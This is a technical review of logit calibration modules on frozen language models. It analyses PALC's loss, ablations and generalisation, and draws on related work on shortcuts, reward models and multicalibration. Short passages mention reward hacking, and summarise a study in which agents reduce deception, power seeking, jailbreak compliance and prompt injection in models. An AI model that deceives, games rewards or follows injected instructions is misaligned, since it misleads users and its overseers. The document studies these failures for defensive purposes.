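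Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks, assuming that the pretrained features are nearly ideal for both old and new inputs and that the new inputs vary in directions absent from the training data. As the features approach the ideal, the error of head-only training on new inputs becomes negligible relative to that of full fine-tuning. In their experiments, full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images (85.1 against 82.9 per cent on average), while head-only training was more accurate on unfamiliar ones (66.2 against 59.3 per cent). The two exceptions among ten tests were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were built to match the original datasets as closely as possible. On CIFAR-10.1, full fine-tuning scored 92.3 per cent and head-only training 82.7 per cent.

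Training the head first and then the whole network did best on average, with 85.7 per cent accuracy on familiar images and 68.9 per cent on unfamiliar ones. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses this two-step method for language models and for LoRA. It finds that the first step enlarges the head's weights, so the features change less in the second, which is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' explanation. Freezing the network is therefore one way to protect its features, but not necessarily the best.

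For logit calibration, "good features" would mean that the hidden state represents what people care about in the same way across topics. For example, a module trained on medical answers can work for legal ones if honesty lies along the same direction in both. If the directions differ, keeping the hidden states intact doesn't help the module transfer.

### Shortcut cues

Good features help only if the module uses them, and it may instead learn an easier cue from the training data. Suppose exactly one response in each pair opens with a friendly acknowledgement, and it is the preferred response in 90 per cent of training pairs but only 40 per cent of pairs seen in deployment. A module that relies on this cue ranks 90 per cent of the training pairs correctly but only 40 per cent of the new ones, which is worse than chance.

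This can happen even when a more stable cue is available. Suppose a second cue, whether the response answers the question, marks the preferred response in 80 per cent of pairs both in training and in use, independently of the first. The best way to combine the two is to add their log-odds, which are 2.2 for the friendly opening and 1.4 for answering the question. Because 2.2 is larger, the opening determines the choice whenever the cues disagree. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore ignores whether the response answers the question, and its accuracy still falls to 40 per cent in use.

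If answering the question marked the preferred response 95 per cent of the time, its log-odds of 2.9 would outweigh those of the friendly opening. But the hidden state might encode this feature so faintly that the module misreads it in one case out of ten. The module's reading of it would then be reliable only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 per cent, of the time, and the friendly opening would again outweigh it. A small module trained in one pass over the data is especially prone to this problem because it is poorly equipped to extract faint features.

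The effect on the win rate is smaller, because the module changes only some responses. If it adds the friendly opening to 30 per cent of them, leaves the rest unchanged, and the added cue has the same value as in the pairs, the win rate with ties counted as half is 62 per cent on familiar prompts (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) and 47 per cent on new ones.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied such cues in classifiers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows water birds mostly against water and land birds mostly against land, and networks trained on it relied on the background. When the background matched the bird in every training image, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4 per cent. The same network reached 94 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain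 grey. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

The remedy was to keep the network and retrain its last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group, where a group is a combination of label and cue. Two of the tests used text. In MultiNLI, which asks how two sentences relate, words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent. In CivilComments, which asks whether a comment is toxic, mentions of particular identities are the misleading cue, and retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent. Average accuracy fell slightly on MultiNLI and from 92.1 to 87.2 per cent on CivilComments. But in artificial images where a very simple cue always matched the label and the real feature was much more complex, the researchers could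 not recover the real feature well from the hidden state.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign ones. Among lesions without a patch, accuracy rose from 64 to 86 per cent on malignant ones but fell from 94 to 78 per cent on benign ones. The new last layer used some units that responded to both lesion and patch, and reweighting such a unit cannot separate the two.

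In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of last-layer retraining comes mainly from better balance between groups, and that retraining on data as unbalanced as the original brings no improvement. So freezing most of a network does not in itself protect against shortcuts. A developer who fits a calibration module to ordinary preference data should expect it to pick up misleading cues from that data, and needs to include pairs in which the response with the cue is not the better one.

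### Implicit and explicit reward models

A module that acts through token probabilities may be particularly prone to using the wording of the training responses as a shortcut. The evidence comes from reward models. The DPO formula defines an implicit reward from the token probabilities of any language model. An explicit reward model, the kind used in RLHF, computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the response. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss, and asked why the implicit kind often generalises worse (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025).

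Their theory assumes that the hidden states are fixed and that training changes only the output head, which is close to logit calibration. Suppose every training response is a single token, with "Yes" preferred to "No". Both responses share the same softmax denominator, which cancels from the difference between their log-probabilities. Each training step therefore changes only the head's rows for "Yes" and "No". The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" never change, so the model's implicit rewards for these two tokens stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and if both kinds of model can fit the training data, the implicit model's accuracy on responses absent from training stays at exactly 50 per cent. The explicit model can succeed because the hidden state after "Sure" may resemble the one after "Yes".

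The same cancellation applies to PALC's matrix W_up. If W_up starts at zero, as the corresponding matrix usually does in LoRA, such data leave the correction for "Sure" at zero, however much the module learns about "Yes". However, Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit reward models can generalise well to unseen prompts when the responses are the same as in training. A module might therefore apply a stock refusal to new topics more easily than a preference expressed in different words for each topic.

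With longer responses, training can move the probability of a paraphrase in the wrong direction. Training's effect on a new response is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the training response and one from the new response. Each term is the similarity of the two tokens' hidden states times a coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, but can be negative when they differ and each would be plausible in the other's place, as with synonyms.

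Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time. Larger experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave a more mixed picture:

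| Training data | Test data | Explicit (% correct) | Implicit (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
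| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but better or about equally well when the topic changed. Razin and colleagues do not explain the advantage on new topics. They do rule out π_ref as the cause of the weakness on new wording, because implicit models trained without it did not close the gap. If π_ref had been the cause, PALC would have avoided the weakness, since its loss also omits π_ref.

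These results apply to logit calibration with two reservations. First, the experiments trained all the weights, so only the theorem covers frozen hidden states. Second, a reward model has to score whatever wording it receives, whereas a calibrated model generates its own. If the module has made "Yes, I agree" likely and that answer suits the new prompt, its failure to generalise to paraphrases does no harm. The failure matters when the new setting requires different words, for example because the user writes in French.

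Ranking accuracy can also overstate how well a model generates text. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained implicit models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The models ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly but could not generate a single correct route. A calibrated model's outputs therefore need to be judged directly, even when its accuracy on preference pairs is high.

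### Multicalibration

The balanced data in the work on shortcuts require a developer to know which groups matter. Multicalibration extends the idea to a large family of overlapping groups, and it comes with a guarantee under covariate shift. Let f(x) be the predicted probability that people prefer the plain answer to a prompt x, and let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If the predictor is calibrated in the statistical sense, a prediction of 0.7 comes true 70 per cent of the time. It is multicalibrated if this also holds, for every predicted value, within every group in the family:

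E[(Y − f(X)) g(X) | f(X) = v] = 0 for every value v and every g in the family

Here g(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, or more generally a weight.

Suppose 75 per cent of users are beginners, who prefer the plain answer with probability 0.9, and 25 per cent are experts, who prefer it with probability 0.1. A predictor that outputs 0.7 for everyone is calibrated, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, but it is wrong about both groups. If the proportions swap, the true average becomes 0.3 and the predictor still outputs 0.7. A predictor multicalibrated for beginners and experts predicts 0.9 for beginners and 0.1 for experts, so it is right on average for any mix of the two.

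The general result, which Wu and colleagues credit to Kim and colleagues, uses the density ratio w(x), the frequency of a prompt in use divided by its frequency in training. In the example, w is 1/3 for beginners and 3 for experts. An average over the distribution in use equals an average over the training distribution with each case weighted by w. So if w belongs to the family of weights, the equation above implies that the errors also cancel in use. The developer does not need to know in advance which shift will occur, as long as the family contains its density ratio.

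This guarantee covers only average errors, so a predictor can satisfy it without distinguishing good responses from bad. Wu and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that a multicalibrated predictor comes within 3ε of the lowest possible squared error on the new distribution. They assume that multiplying any weight in the family by a relevant density ratio gives another member, and that the family is rich enough to improve on a constant prediction wherever the ideal predictor clearly does. For a predictor with ten possible values and ε = 0.01, the permitted multicalibration error is ε⁶/(256 × 10²), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Developers can use the theorem to decide which groups to check, but the error it requires is not a realistic target for training.

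Multicalibration methods, like logit calibration, can leave a trained predictor unchanged and add corrections to its output. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, analyse a procedure that repeatedly finds the group with the largest remaining error, corrects for it, and stops once no group's error exceeds a set tolerance. They conclude that success under covariate shift depends on how well the learned family of functions represents the density ratio. They also show by simulation that a predictor with lower overall error can have larger errors within subgroups. The same could happen with PALC, because its loss is an average over all pairs.

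None of this theory covers generated text. A developer could apply it to the preference probabilities that a calibrated model implies for pairs of responses, but only for groups that the module can identify from the hidden state. The guarantee is weaker still under concept shift. Wu and colleagues extend the groups to depend on Y as well as X, and show that no adjustment based only on the prediction can improve that prediction much. Using other information in the prompt may still improve predictions.

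### Conditions that an experiment could check

Together these results imply six conditions for a calibration module to keep its advantage over the frozen model on new prompts and contexts.

1. The training data cover the new inputs. To check this, train a classifier to tell bottleneck vectors from training apart from those in use, with equal numbers of each. Its odds estimate the density ratio. If odds of 100 to 1 are common, the training data say little about the new inputs, and the module's advantage should shrink as the odds grow.

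2. The preference rule is the same given what the module can read. Collect new judgements and group the pairs by the probability that the calibrated model implies. Where it implies 0.7, people should choose the favoured response about 70 per cent of the time in each context separately.

3. The relevant feature survives the bottleneck. Fit one simple classifier of preferences to the full hidden state and another to the bottleneck, both on balanced data. If only the first succeeds on new topics, a wider or better-trained bottleneck could help. If both fail, retraining the module on the same hidden states probably won't.

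4. The module does not depend on shortcuts. Build pairs in which the better response lacks the friendly opening, the greater length or whatever else marked preferred responses in training. Accuracy on these pairs should stay above 50 per cent, and if it does not, retraining on balanced pairs should raise it.

5. The preference does not depend on particular words. Choose prompts whose good answers need vocabulary that is rare in the training responses, or another language, and compare the win rate with that on prompts where the familiar words fit. A large gap would point to the weakness that Razin and colleagues found.

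6. The correction works on the module's own text. Let people compare continuations with and without the module from three kinds of partial response, taken from the dataset, from the frozen model and from the calibrated model. If the module helps only on the first kind, its training on other writers' responses is the likely cause, and a higher γ should make the problem worse.

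## Experiment: PALC on a 7-billion-parameter model

The most direct evidence about calibration modules comes from Lee and In's experiment on PALC. Because the test prompts came from the training dataset, the experiment shows at most whether the module works on prompts from that dataset. If it fails on those, it has no advantage to carry over to new prompts and contexts. The experiment's details and figures come from Paper Notes' summary.

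### How Lee and In trained and tested the module

The frozen model was a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B (2023) that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses. The preference dataset was HH-RLHF, where "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless". A tenth of it was used for testing and the rest for training. The module had a bottleneck of 256 units and was trained on each training pair once, with 16 pairs per weight update and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

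Lee and In compared two methods by having each respond to the same prompts. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, then judged the responses on helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insightfulness. The win rates count a tie as half a win. Using a model as the judge makes hundreds of comparisons practical, but its criteria differ from those behind the training data. The annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness, so they had less reason to reward insightfulness. A module could learn their preferences exactly and still lose on that criterion. A modest win rate can therefore mean that the module learned little, or that the judge and the annotators favor different responses.

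### A preference loss with no reference model

Lee and In's loss is that of DPO without the π_ref terms:

−log σ(β[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)])

Here π is the calibrated model, and only the response tokens count. Lee and In trusted the frozen weights to constrain the result, and they also wanted to avoid running a second model during training. According to the summary, this saves about half the memory and half the time.

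The saving is real for ordinary DPO, where training changes the weights and developers usually keep a copy of the original model. In logit calibration, the original is the frozen model, which already computes its logits l at every training step so that the module can add m to them. Applying the softmax to l gives π_ref with almost no extra computation, so PALC could have kept DPO's comparison without a second model. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* also freezes its base model, but it keeps the π_ref terms in its loss.

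Dropping the π_ref terms changes which pairs the module learns from. Each training step weights each pair by σ(−β × margin), where the margin is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO measures the margin relative to π_ref, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half. Without π_ref, the starting margin depends heavily on length. Suppose tokens have an average log-probability of −1.5. A preferred response of 100 tokens then has a log-probability of −150 and a rejected response of 50 tokens has −75, so the margin is −75. With β = 0.1, the pair's weight is σ(7.5), or more than 0.999. If the preferred response is the shorter one, the margin is +75 and the weight is less than 0.001.

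Unless the loss averages over tokens, the module learns almost entirely from pairs in which the preferred response is longer. It could therefore learn to use length as a shortcut and write longer responses, which a judge biased toward long answers would reward. Comparing response lengths with and without the module would be an easy check.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) rates losses without a reference model as very efficient but vulnerable to reward hacking unless developers add regularisation. Reward hacking occurs when a model improves its training score in unintended ways. One such loss, contrastive preference optimisation, replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution and adds the standard text-prediction loss to compensate, but PALC's loss has no such added term.

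### How the preferred response can become less likely

A loss that depends only on a margin can improve while the log-probability of the preferred response falls, provided that of the rejected response falls more. Researchers have often observed this in DPO. To see how this happens, let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to the weights. A small training step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to g_w · (g_w − g_l), and that of the rejected response in proportion to g_l · (g_w − g_l).

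Suppose g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The two products are −1 and −3, so both responses become less likely while the margin grows by 2. This can happen when g_l points in roughly the same direction as g_w but is larger, for instance because the rejected response is a longer version of the preferred one. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the comparison gives no information about their quality.

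The calculation applies to whichever weights are being trained, including those of a module on a frozen model. Freezing does help when each response is a single token and only W_up changes. A step then raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, so the preferred token always becomes more likely. This is not guaranteed for longer responses, because a change that helps at one position also affects the logits at others.

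*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and recommends training on pairs with sufficiently distinct preferences. Its CHES score may help select these pairs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that Bradley-Terry-style losses contain a structural conflict between telling responses apart and generating good ones, and uses this conflict to explain why models sometimes collapse on complex tasks.

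One remedy is to apply sharpness-aware minimisation at the output layer. This training method looks for weights at which the loss stays low after a small disturbance. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, 2026) disturbs only the output layer, which takes very little computation, and reports consistent improvements to DPO on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The technique should be easy to try on a calibration module.

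Restoring π_ref to PALC's loss would not rule out likelihood displacement, because it occurs in DPO. Recording the log-probability of the preferred responses in the test data before and after training, separately from the margin, would detect it.

### Results against the frozen model and six rivals

Lee and In compared PALC with the frozen model, with DPO and with five methods that don't change the model's weights. Two of the five add the same vector to the hidden states throughout generation. CAA (contrastive activation addition) computes this vector as an average difference between the hidden states of contrasting examples, while BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation) trains it on preference pairs. RE-Control computes a new change to the hidden states for each token by following the gradient of a value function. The other two methods use a second 7-billion-parameter model to influence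 the choice of each token. ARGS uses a reward model designed for complete responses to score unfinished ones. GenARM avoids this mismatch by using a reward model that scores each next token.

Every percentage in the results corresponds to a whole number of comparisons out of 300, so the table gives counts. The ranges and implied win rates are calculated from those counts.

| PALC compared with | Wins / ties / losses | PALC's win rate, ties as half (%) | 95% range | Rival's implied win rate against the frozen model (%) | Rival's running time (frozen model = 1) |
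|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 164 / 21 / 115 | 58.2 | 53–64 | – | 1.00 |
| CAA | 228 / 7 / 65 | 77.2 | 72–82 | 29 | 1.40 |
| RE-Control | 173 / 24 / 103 | 61.7 | 56–67 | 46 | 1.30 |
| ARGS | 166 / 1 / 133 | 55.5 | 50–61 | 53 | 4.40 |
| BiPO | 136 / 22 / 142 | 49.0 | 44–54 | 59 | 1.22 |
| GenARM | 131 / 4 / 165 | 44.3 | 39–50 | 64 | 3.17 |
| DPO | 118 / 11 / 171 | 41.2 | 36–47 | 67 | – |

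The module helps on familiar prompts, since its range against the frozen model lies entirely above 50 per cent. The gain is modest, though, as the judge preferred the response without the module in 115 of 300 cases.

The results only partly support Lee and In's claim that PALC outperforms most methods of its kind. PALC scored higher than three of the five methods it was compared with, but only its wins over CAA and RE-Control are clearly more than chance, because the range for its win rate against ARGS reaches down to 50 per cent. PALC was level with BiPO and did worse than GenARM.

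PALC's wins also came against weak baselines. If the Bradley-Terry model holds between methods, the log-odds of their win rates can be subtracted. PALC's log-odds are 0.33 against the frozen model and 1.22 against CAA, which puts CAA 0.89 below the frozen model, an implied win rate of 29 per cent against it. These estimates are uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Even so, CAA seems to have made the responses worse, while RE-Control and ARGS made no clear difference. The three methods that improved on the frozen model all equalled or beat PALC.

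CAA's result may depend heavily on how and where Lee and In applied it. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) builds its steering vectors from as few as a hundred preference pairs and reports that they never did worse than DPO. However, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) say in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* that how generally steering vectors work in practice is poorly understood, and they examine how well the vectors transfer between writing tasks and combine several traits. Because the evidence is mixed, beating one steering vector by a large margin is a poor measure of PALC's strength.

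The draw with BiPO matters more for robustness. BiPO adds the same vector to the hidden states in every conversation, while PALC uses 9.2 million parameters to compute a new correction for each token. On these prompts the extra flexibility brought no visible benefit. The comparison isn't a pure test of flexibility, because later layers process BiPO's vector and can make its effect depend on the text. A cleaner test would replace m with its average over many positions, which turns the module into a fixed bias on each token. If the win rate stayed near 58 per cent, the module would have learned a general style but not when to apply it, and would fail on preference reversals that the frozen model doesn't already handle.

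GenARM is the rival most similar to PALC, because it also combines a learned correction with the frozen model's next-token scores. But its correction comes from a full language model, which takes the text itself as input and has about 760 times as many parameters as PALC's correction module. GenARM had 165 wins to PALC's 131, which suggests that a richer correction to the same scores can do more, although the range only just excludes a draw.

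### Speed and training cost

PALC's clearest advantage is its speed. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the frozen model took 1.79 seconds to write 128 tokens, and PALC took 1.93 seconds, or 1.08 times as long. GenARM took 5.67 seconds and ARGS took 7.88. All times are averages over ten runs.

The smaller differences probably have more to do with software than with the methods themselves. Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state takes a few thousand additions, which is negligible next to the computation in a 7-billion-parameter model. CAA and BiPO both do essentially this during generation, yet CAA took 40 per cent longer than the frozen model and BiPO 22 per cent longer. PALC took 8 per cent longer, although it adds only 0.13 per cent to the parameter count.

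GenARM's disadvantage depends on the relative sizes of the reward model and the model it guides. Here they were the same size, but adding a 7-billion-parameter reward model to a 65-billion-parameter model would increase the parameters in use by only about 11 per cent. *UniARM* (2026) describes GenARM as using small reward models to guide a frozen model, and its own experiments include weaker models that guide stronger ones.

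A model trained with DPO needs no extra component, so it should run as fast as the frozen model. DPO also performed better than PALC in this experiment. But PALC needs fewer resources to train, users can strengthen or switch off its correction, and several modules can share one frozen model.

Paper Notes says that PALC saves more than 99 per cent of the computation DPO needs. That figure is right for the number of trained parameters but too high for the computation used in training. A backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. For each pair, full DPO therefore needs the equivalent of three forward passes for the model in training and one for the reference model. PALC still needs one forward pass through the frozen model, so it saves about three quarters of the computation. It also avoids nearly all the optimiser memory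 needed to train 7 billion weights.

### Varying the bottleneck and the scaling factor

Lee and In repeated the comparison with the frozen model for five bottleneck widths and four scaling factors. The quality score is GPT-5's rating of the responses. The parameter counts follow from the dimensions of the two matrices.

| Setting | Trained parameters (millions) | Win rate, ties as half (%) | Quality score |
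|---|---|---|---|
| B = 16, γ = 1 | 0.6 | 53.7 | 3.84 |
| B = 64, γ = 1 | 2.3 | 54.7 | 3.96 |
| B = 256, γ = 1 | 9.2 | 58.2 | 3.96 |
| B = 1,024, γ = 1 | 37 | 56.5 | 3.91 |
| B = 4,096, γ = 1 | 148 | 18.3 | 2.15 |
| B = 256, γ = 0.5 | 9.2 | 55.3 | 3.96 |
| B = 256, γ = 3 | 9.2 | 56.0 | 3.95 |
| B = 256, γ = 10 | 9.2 | 38.7 | 3.07 |

These percentages are also consistent with 300 comparisons each. With that many, the margin of error is about 5 points either way for a single percentage and nearly 8 for the difference between two independent ones. The margin for a difference is smaller if all settings were tested on the same prompts, but the 4.5-point difference between B = 16 and B = 256 would exceed it only if results on individual prompts had a correlation of about 0.66 or more between the two settings.

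The four narrower bottlenecks may well be equally good. Their win rates have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, less than the 2.8 or so that chance alone would produce between independent samples. The quality scores are consistent with this, since B = 64 and B = 256 have the same score. B = 256 may not be the best width either. Its 58.2 per cent win rate in this comparison is also the headline result, so Lee and In seem to have used the same 300 prompts to choose the width and to measure its performance. The best of several noisy results is on average too high, so a fresh sample would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

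At B = 16, the 95 per cent range is about 48 to 59, so the smallest module may have no advantage over the frozen model.

Noise can't explain the collapse at B = 4,096. The summary attributes it to overfitting, where a module with so many parameters picks up accidental patterns in the training data. That is possible, but the module trains on each pair only once, which limits how much it can gain from memorising. And any pattern that runs through the whole dataset will also appear in the held-out tenth.

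The correction may have become too strong. Each entry of m is a sum over the B bottleneck units, and with the usual optimisers each weight moves by a similar amount per update, however wide the layer. If the units' contributions do not cancel out, a bottleneck 16 times as wide can produce a correction up to 16 times as large. A tenfold increase (γ = 10) was enough to make the B = 256 module perform worse than the frozen model. Running the wide module with γ = 1/16 would test this explanation without retraining. If the win rate recovered, the problem would be the strength of the correction, not what the module had learned.

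The win rate hardly changes between γ = 0.5 and γ = 3, so users have some freedom in setting the correction strength. A correction that multiplies a token's odds by 1.5 at γ = 1 multiplies them by 1.2 at γ = 0.5, by 3.4 at γ = 3 and by 58 at γ = 10. The choice of γ may matter more on unfamiliar prompts, because a mistaken correction does more damage when it is stronger. According to Paper Notes, one limit of the method is that the best γ may vary by task.

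Both collapses are evidence against the claim that the frozen base is a sufficient constraint. The base was frozen in every run, including the one that won only 18.3 per cent of comparisons. Freezing fixes the logits that the module starts from, but neither freezing nor the loss limits the size of m. That limit has to come from the learning rate, the single pass and the width, so a developer who changes any of these for a new dataset would have to find a safe combination again.

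### Are human preferences low-dimensional?

Lee and In conclude from these tests that human preferences concentrate on "surprisingly low-dimensional manifolds", meaning that a few independent directions of correction capture most of what people want. This claim bears on robustness because, if it were true in general, a small module could represent everything that matters, including how preferences differ between contexts.

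The similar results from B = 16 to B = 1,024 are compatible with the claim, but they would look the same if every module had learned one simple pattern that the judge scores highly. The collapse at B = 4,096 isn't evidence about preferences, because a module with 4,096 units can produce any correction that one with 256 can if the weights of the extra units are set to zero. The wide module failed because training didn't find a good solution, although one existed.

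The comparison with DPO also limits the conclusion. PALC won 118 comparisons and DPO won 171, so PALC failed to learn something that can be learned from the same kind of preference data. Learning it might require more directions, or changes in earlier layers that no correction at the output can reproduce. Until someone tests which explanation is right, the ablation results apply only to the part of the preferences that PALC learned.

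Better support comes from methods that act inside the model. BiPO tied with PALC using a single trained direction. The LessWrong post *alignment may be localized* reports that a low-rank reconstruction of the changes preference training makes in a model keeps nearly the full effect, though the effect was concentrated around the middle layers. The post lists its limitations as covering one model family, relatively few prompts and a single alignment dataset. A low-rank change in the middle of a network can have a complicated effect on the logits, so these findings don't imply that the correction at the output is also low-dimensional.

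A proper test would compare the effective dimension of W_up W_down after training with that of a module trained on the same pairs with the labels "preferred" and "rejected" swapped at random. If the second module had just as few strong directions, the low dimension would come from the training method. Repeating the measurement on datasets with more varied preferences would show whether the low dimension depends on HH-RLHF.

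Even a sound result on HH-RLHF would not account for context. Suppose the ideal corrections for ten kinds of user lie in ten independent directions. A module trained on data that don't identify the user learns a single direction, roughly the average of the ten corrections. The preferences would then seem one-dimensional, though a module that adapts to each kind of user would need ten dimensions. Low dimension in pooled data may therefore mean that averaging has removed the differences between contexts.

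### What the experiment leaves untested

Lee and In used one frozen model, one dataset and one judge, which the summary lists as a limitation. They ran only the mildest test of robustness, with no second dataset, reworded prompts or preference reversals. LLaMA-7B is also more than three years old. Current models have usually had extensive preference training already, so a module would have to improve on a frozen model that starts much closer to what people want. The 58.2 per cent measured here can't be used to infer the size of that improvement.

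Methods of this kind can be tested on other datasets. *Pref-CTRL*, which edits hidden states, outperformed RE-Control on two benchmark datasets and generalised better to datasets from other domains. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of PALC or an independent replication of the original result.

Testing whether PALC's advantage holds on new prompts would need a larger sample. Its advantage over the frozen model is 8 points. With 300 comparisons on familiar prompts and 300 on new ones, the margin of error on the difference between the two win rates is also nearly 8 points, so a loss of half the advantage could go undetected. Researchers would need about 1,400 comparisons on each kind of prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point drop.

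## Experiments: other output-level corrections on data they were not fitted to

PALC beat its frozen model on prompts from the dataset it was trained on, but no published test has tried it on other datasets. Other researchers have added learned corrections to the outputs of frozen models, and a few have tested them on data they were not fitted to. Their methods differ from PALC in what they correct and what they learn from, so their results apply to PALC only in part.

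### What a held-out test should hold out

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set out clear criteria for such tests. They let AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure, the agents tuned their methods on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another hidden.

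The hidden benchmark had to come from a different distribution, so that memorising the other benchmarks would not help, but it also had to test the same mechanism. A model may lie because it is under pressure or because it is instructed to, and a method that reduces one kind of lying may not reduce the other. The same condition makes sense for preferences, because if a module has learned to make answers polite, testing their accuracy does not measure how well the politeness generalises.

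Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks tested three kinds of generalisation:

- New scenarios: the benchmark stays the same, but the test uses a separate set of situations. For power seeking, these were text-adventure games that the agents had not tuned on.
- A new domain: the test uses a different dataset. For hallucination, it asked whether summaries were consistent with their sources.
- A new task format: the model has to do a different kind of task. For prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model processes, the test put the model in charge of software tools.

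Eight of the ten failures occurred in tests on a new domain, and two of those eight tests also changed the format. The remaining two failures occurred in tests where only the scenarios were new. A random split like the one in PALC's experiment is an easier test than any of these.

For all ten failures, the agents' best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents tuned on a single benchmark, however, the result did not generalise. These methods changed the models' weights, so they are only an analogy for logit calibration, but the second finding gives a reason to doubt that PALC, which learned from HH-RLHF alone, would generalise. This concern applies less strongly to PALC because each team of agents picked the best of roughly 150 methods, and such a search can fit the quirks of a benchmark far more closely than a single training run does.

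Two other features of the design would improve tests of calibration modules. First, Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one on new conversations that another model invented. PALC's experiment doesn't seem to separate choosing from testing in this way. Second, Chen and colleagues checked for side effects, though the check was coarse because, with 200 prompts per test, only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points would have disqualified a method. Scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

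### Three logits and a political label

Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, tested a much smaller correction than PALC's. They asked frozen models to label tweets as politically Left, Center or Right. Qwen-2.5-7B answered Left almost regardless of the true label. Yet the three groups fell roughly in order along one direction in its hidden states, at least for the two topics they plotted. The hidden states seemed to contain information about stance that the model made little use of in its output.

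The correction computes two numbers from the hidden state h. The first, s = v_s·h + b_s, can be positive or negative. The second, g = log(1 + exp(v_g·h + b_g)), is always positive. They change the three logits as follows:

z_L′ = z_L − s − g/2

z_C′ = z_C + μg

z_R′ = z_R + μs − g/2

A positive s moves the answer from Left towards Right, g moves it towards Center, and μ is a learned number between 0 and 1. If the logits for Left, Center and Right are 2, 1 and 0, Left has a probability of 67 per cent and Right 9 per cent. With s = 3, μ = 0.5 and g close to zero, Left falls to 5 per cent and Right rises to 59 per cent. For Llama-3-8B the correction has about 8,200 trained parameters, nearly all of them in the two vectors v_s and v_g.

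Xia and colleagues fitted the correction to 20 per cent of the labelled tweets in MITweet, a dataset covering twelve political topics. The table also gives macro-F1, which averages the scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B: accuracy / macro-F1 (%) | Llama-3-8B: accuracy / macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 44.9 / 36.6 | 47.0 / 37.4 |
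| Labels explained in the prompt | 49.3 / 32.2 | 50.8 / 33.0 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 48.9 / 37.9 | 54.4 / 37.0 |
| Logit correction | 65.9 / 48.4 | 66.8 / 50.8 |

The corrected models did better than BERTweet, a smaller language model that other researchers had fully fine-tuned for the task, which reached 62.5 per cent. The gain is not just from switching from always giving one label to always giving another. A model that always gave the same label could reach 65.9 per cent accuracy if that label were common enough, but its macro-F1 would be only about 26.

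A fixed bias against Left might still account for much of the improvement, given how strongly Qwen favoured that answer. The natural control would add a separate constant to each logit, independent of the hidden state h. Without that comparison, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from using h.

Xia and colleagues describe their results as performance on the full benchmark. If that included the tweets used for fitting, the figures are somewhat too high. In the worst case, with every fitted tweet labelled correctly, accuracy on the remaining 80 per cent of tweets would be 57 per cent for Qwen and 59 per cent for Llama. Both are still well above the uncorrected models' accuracy, so the main result would still hold.

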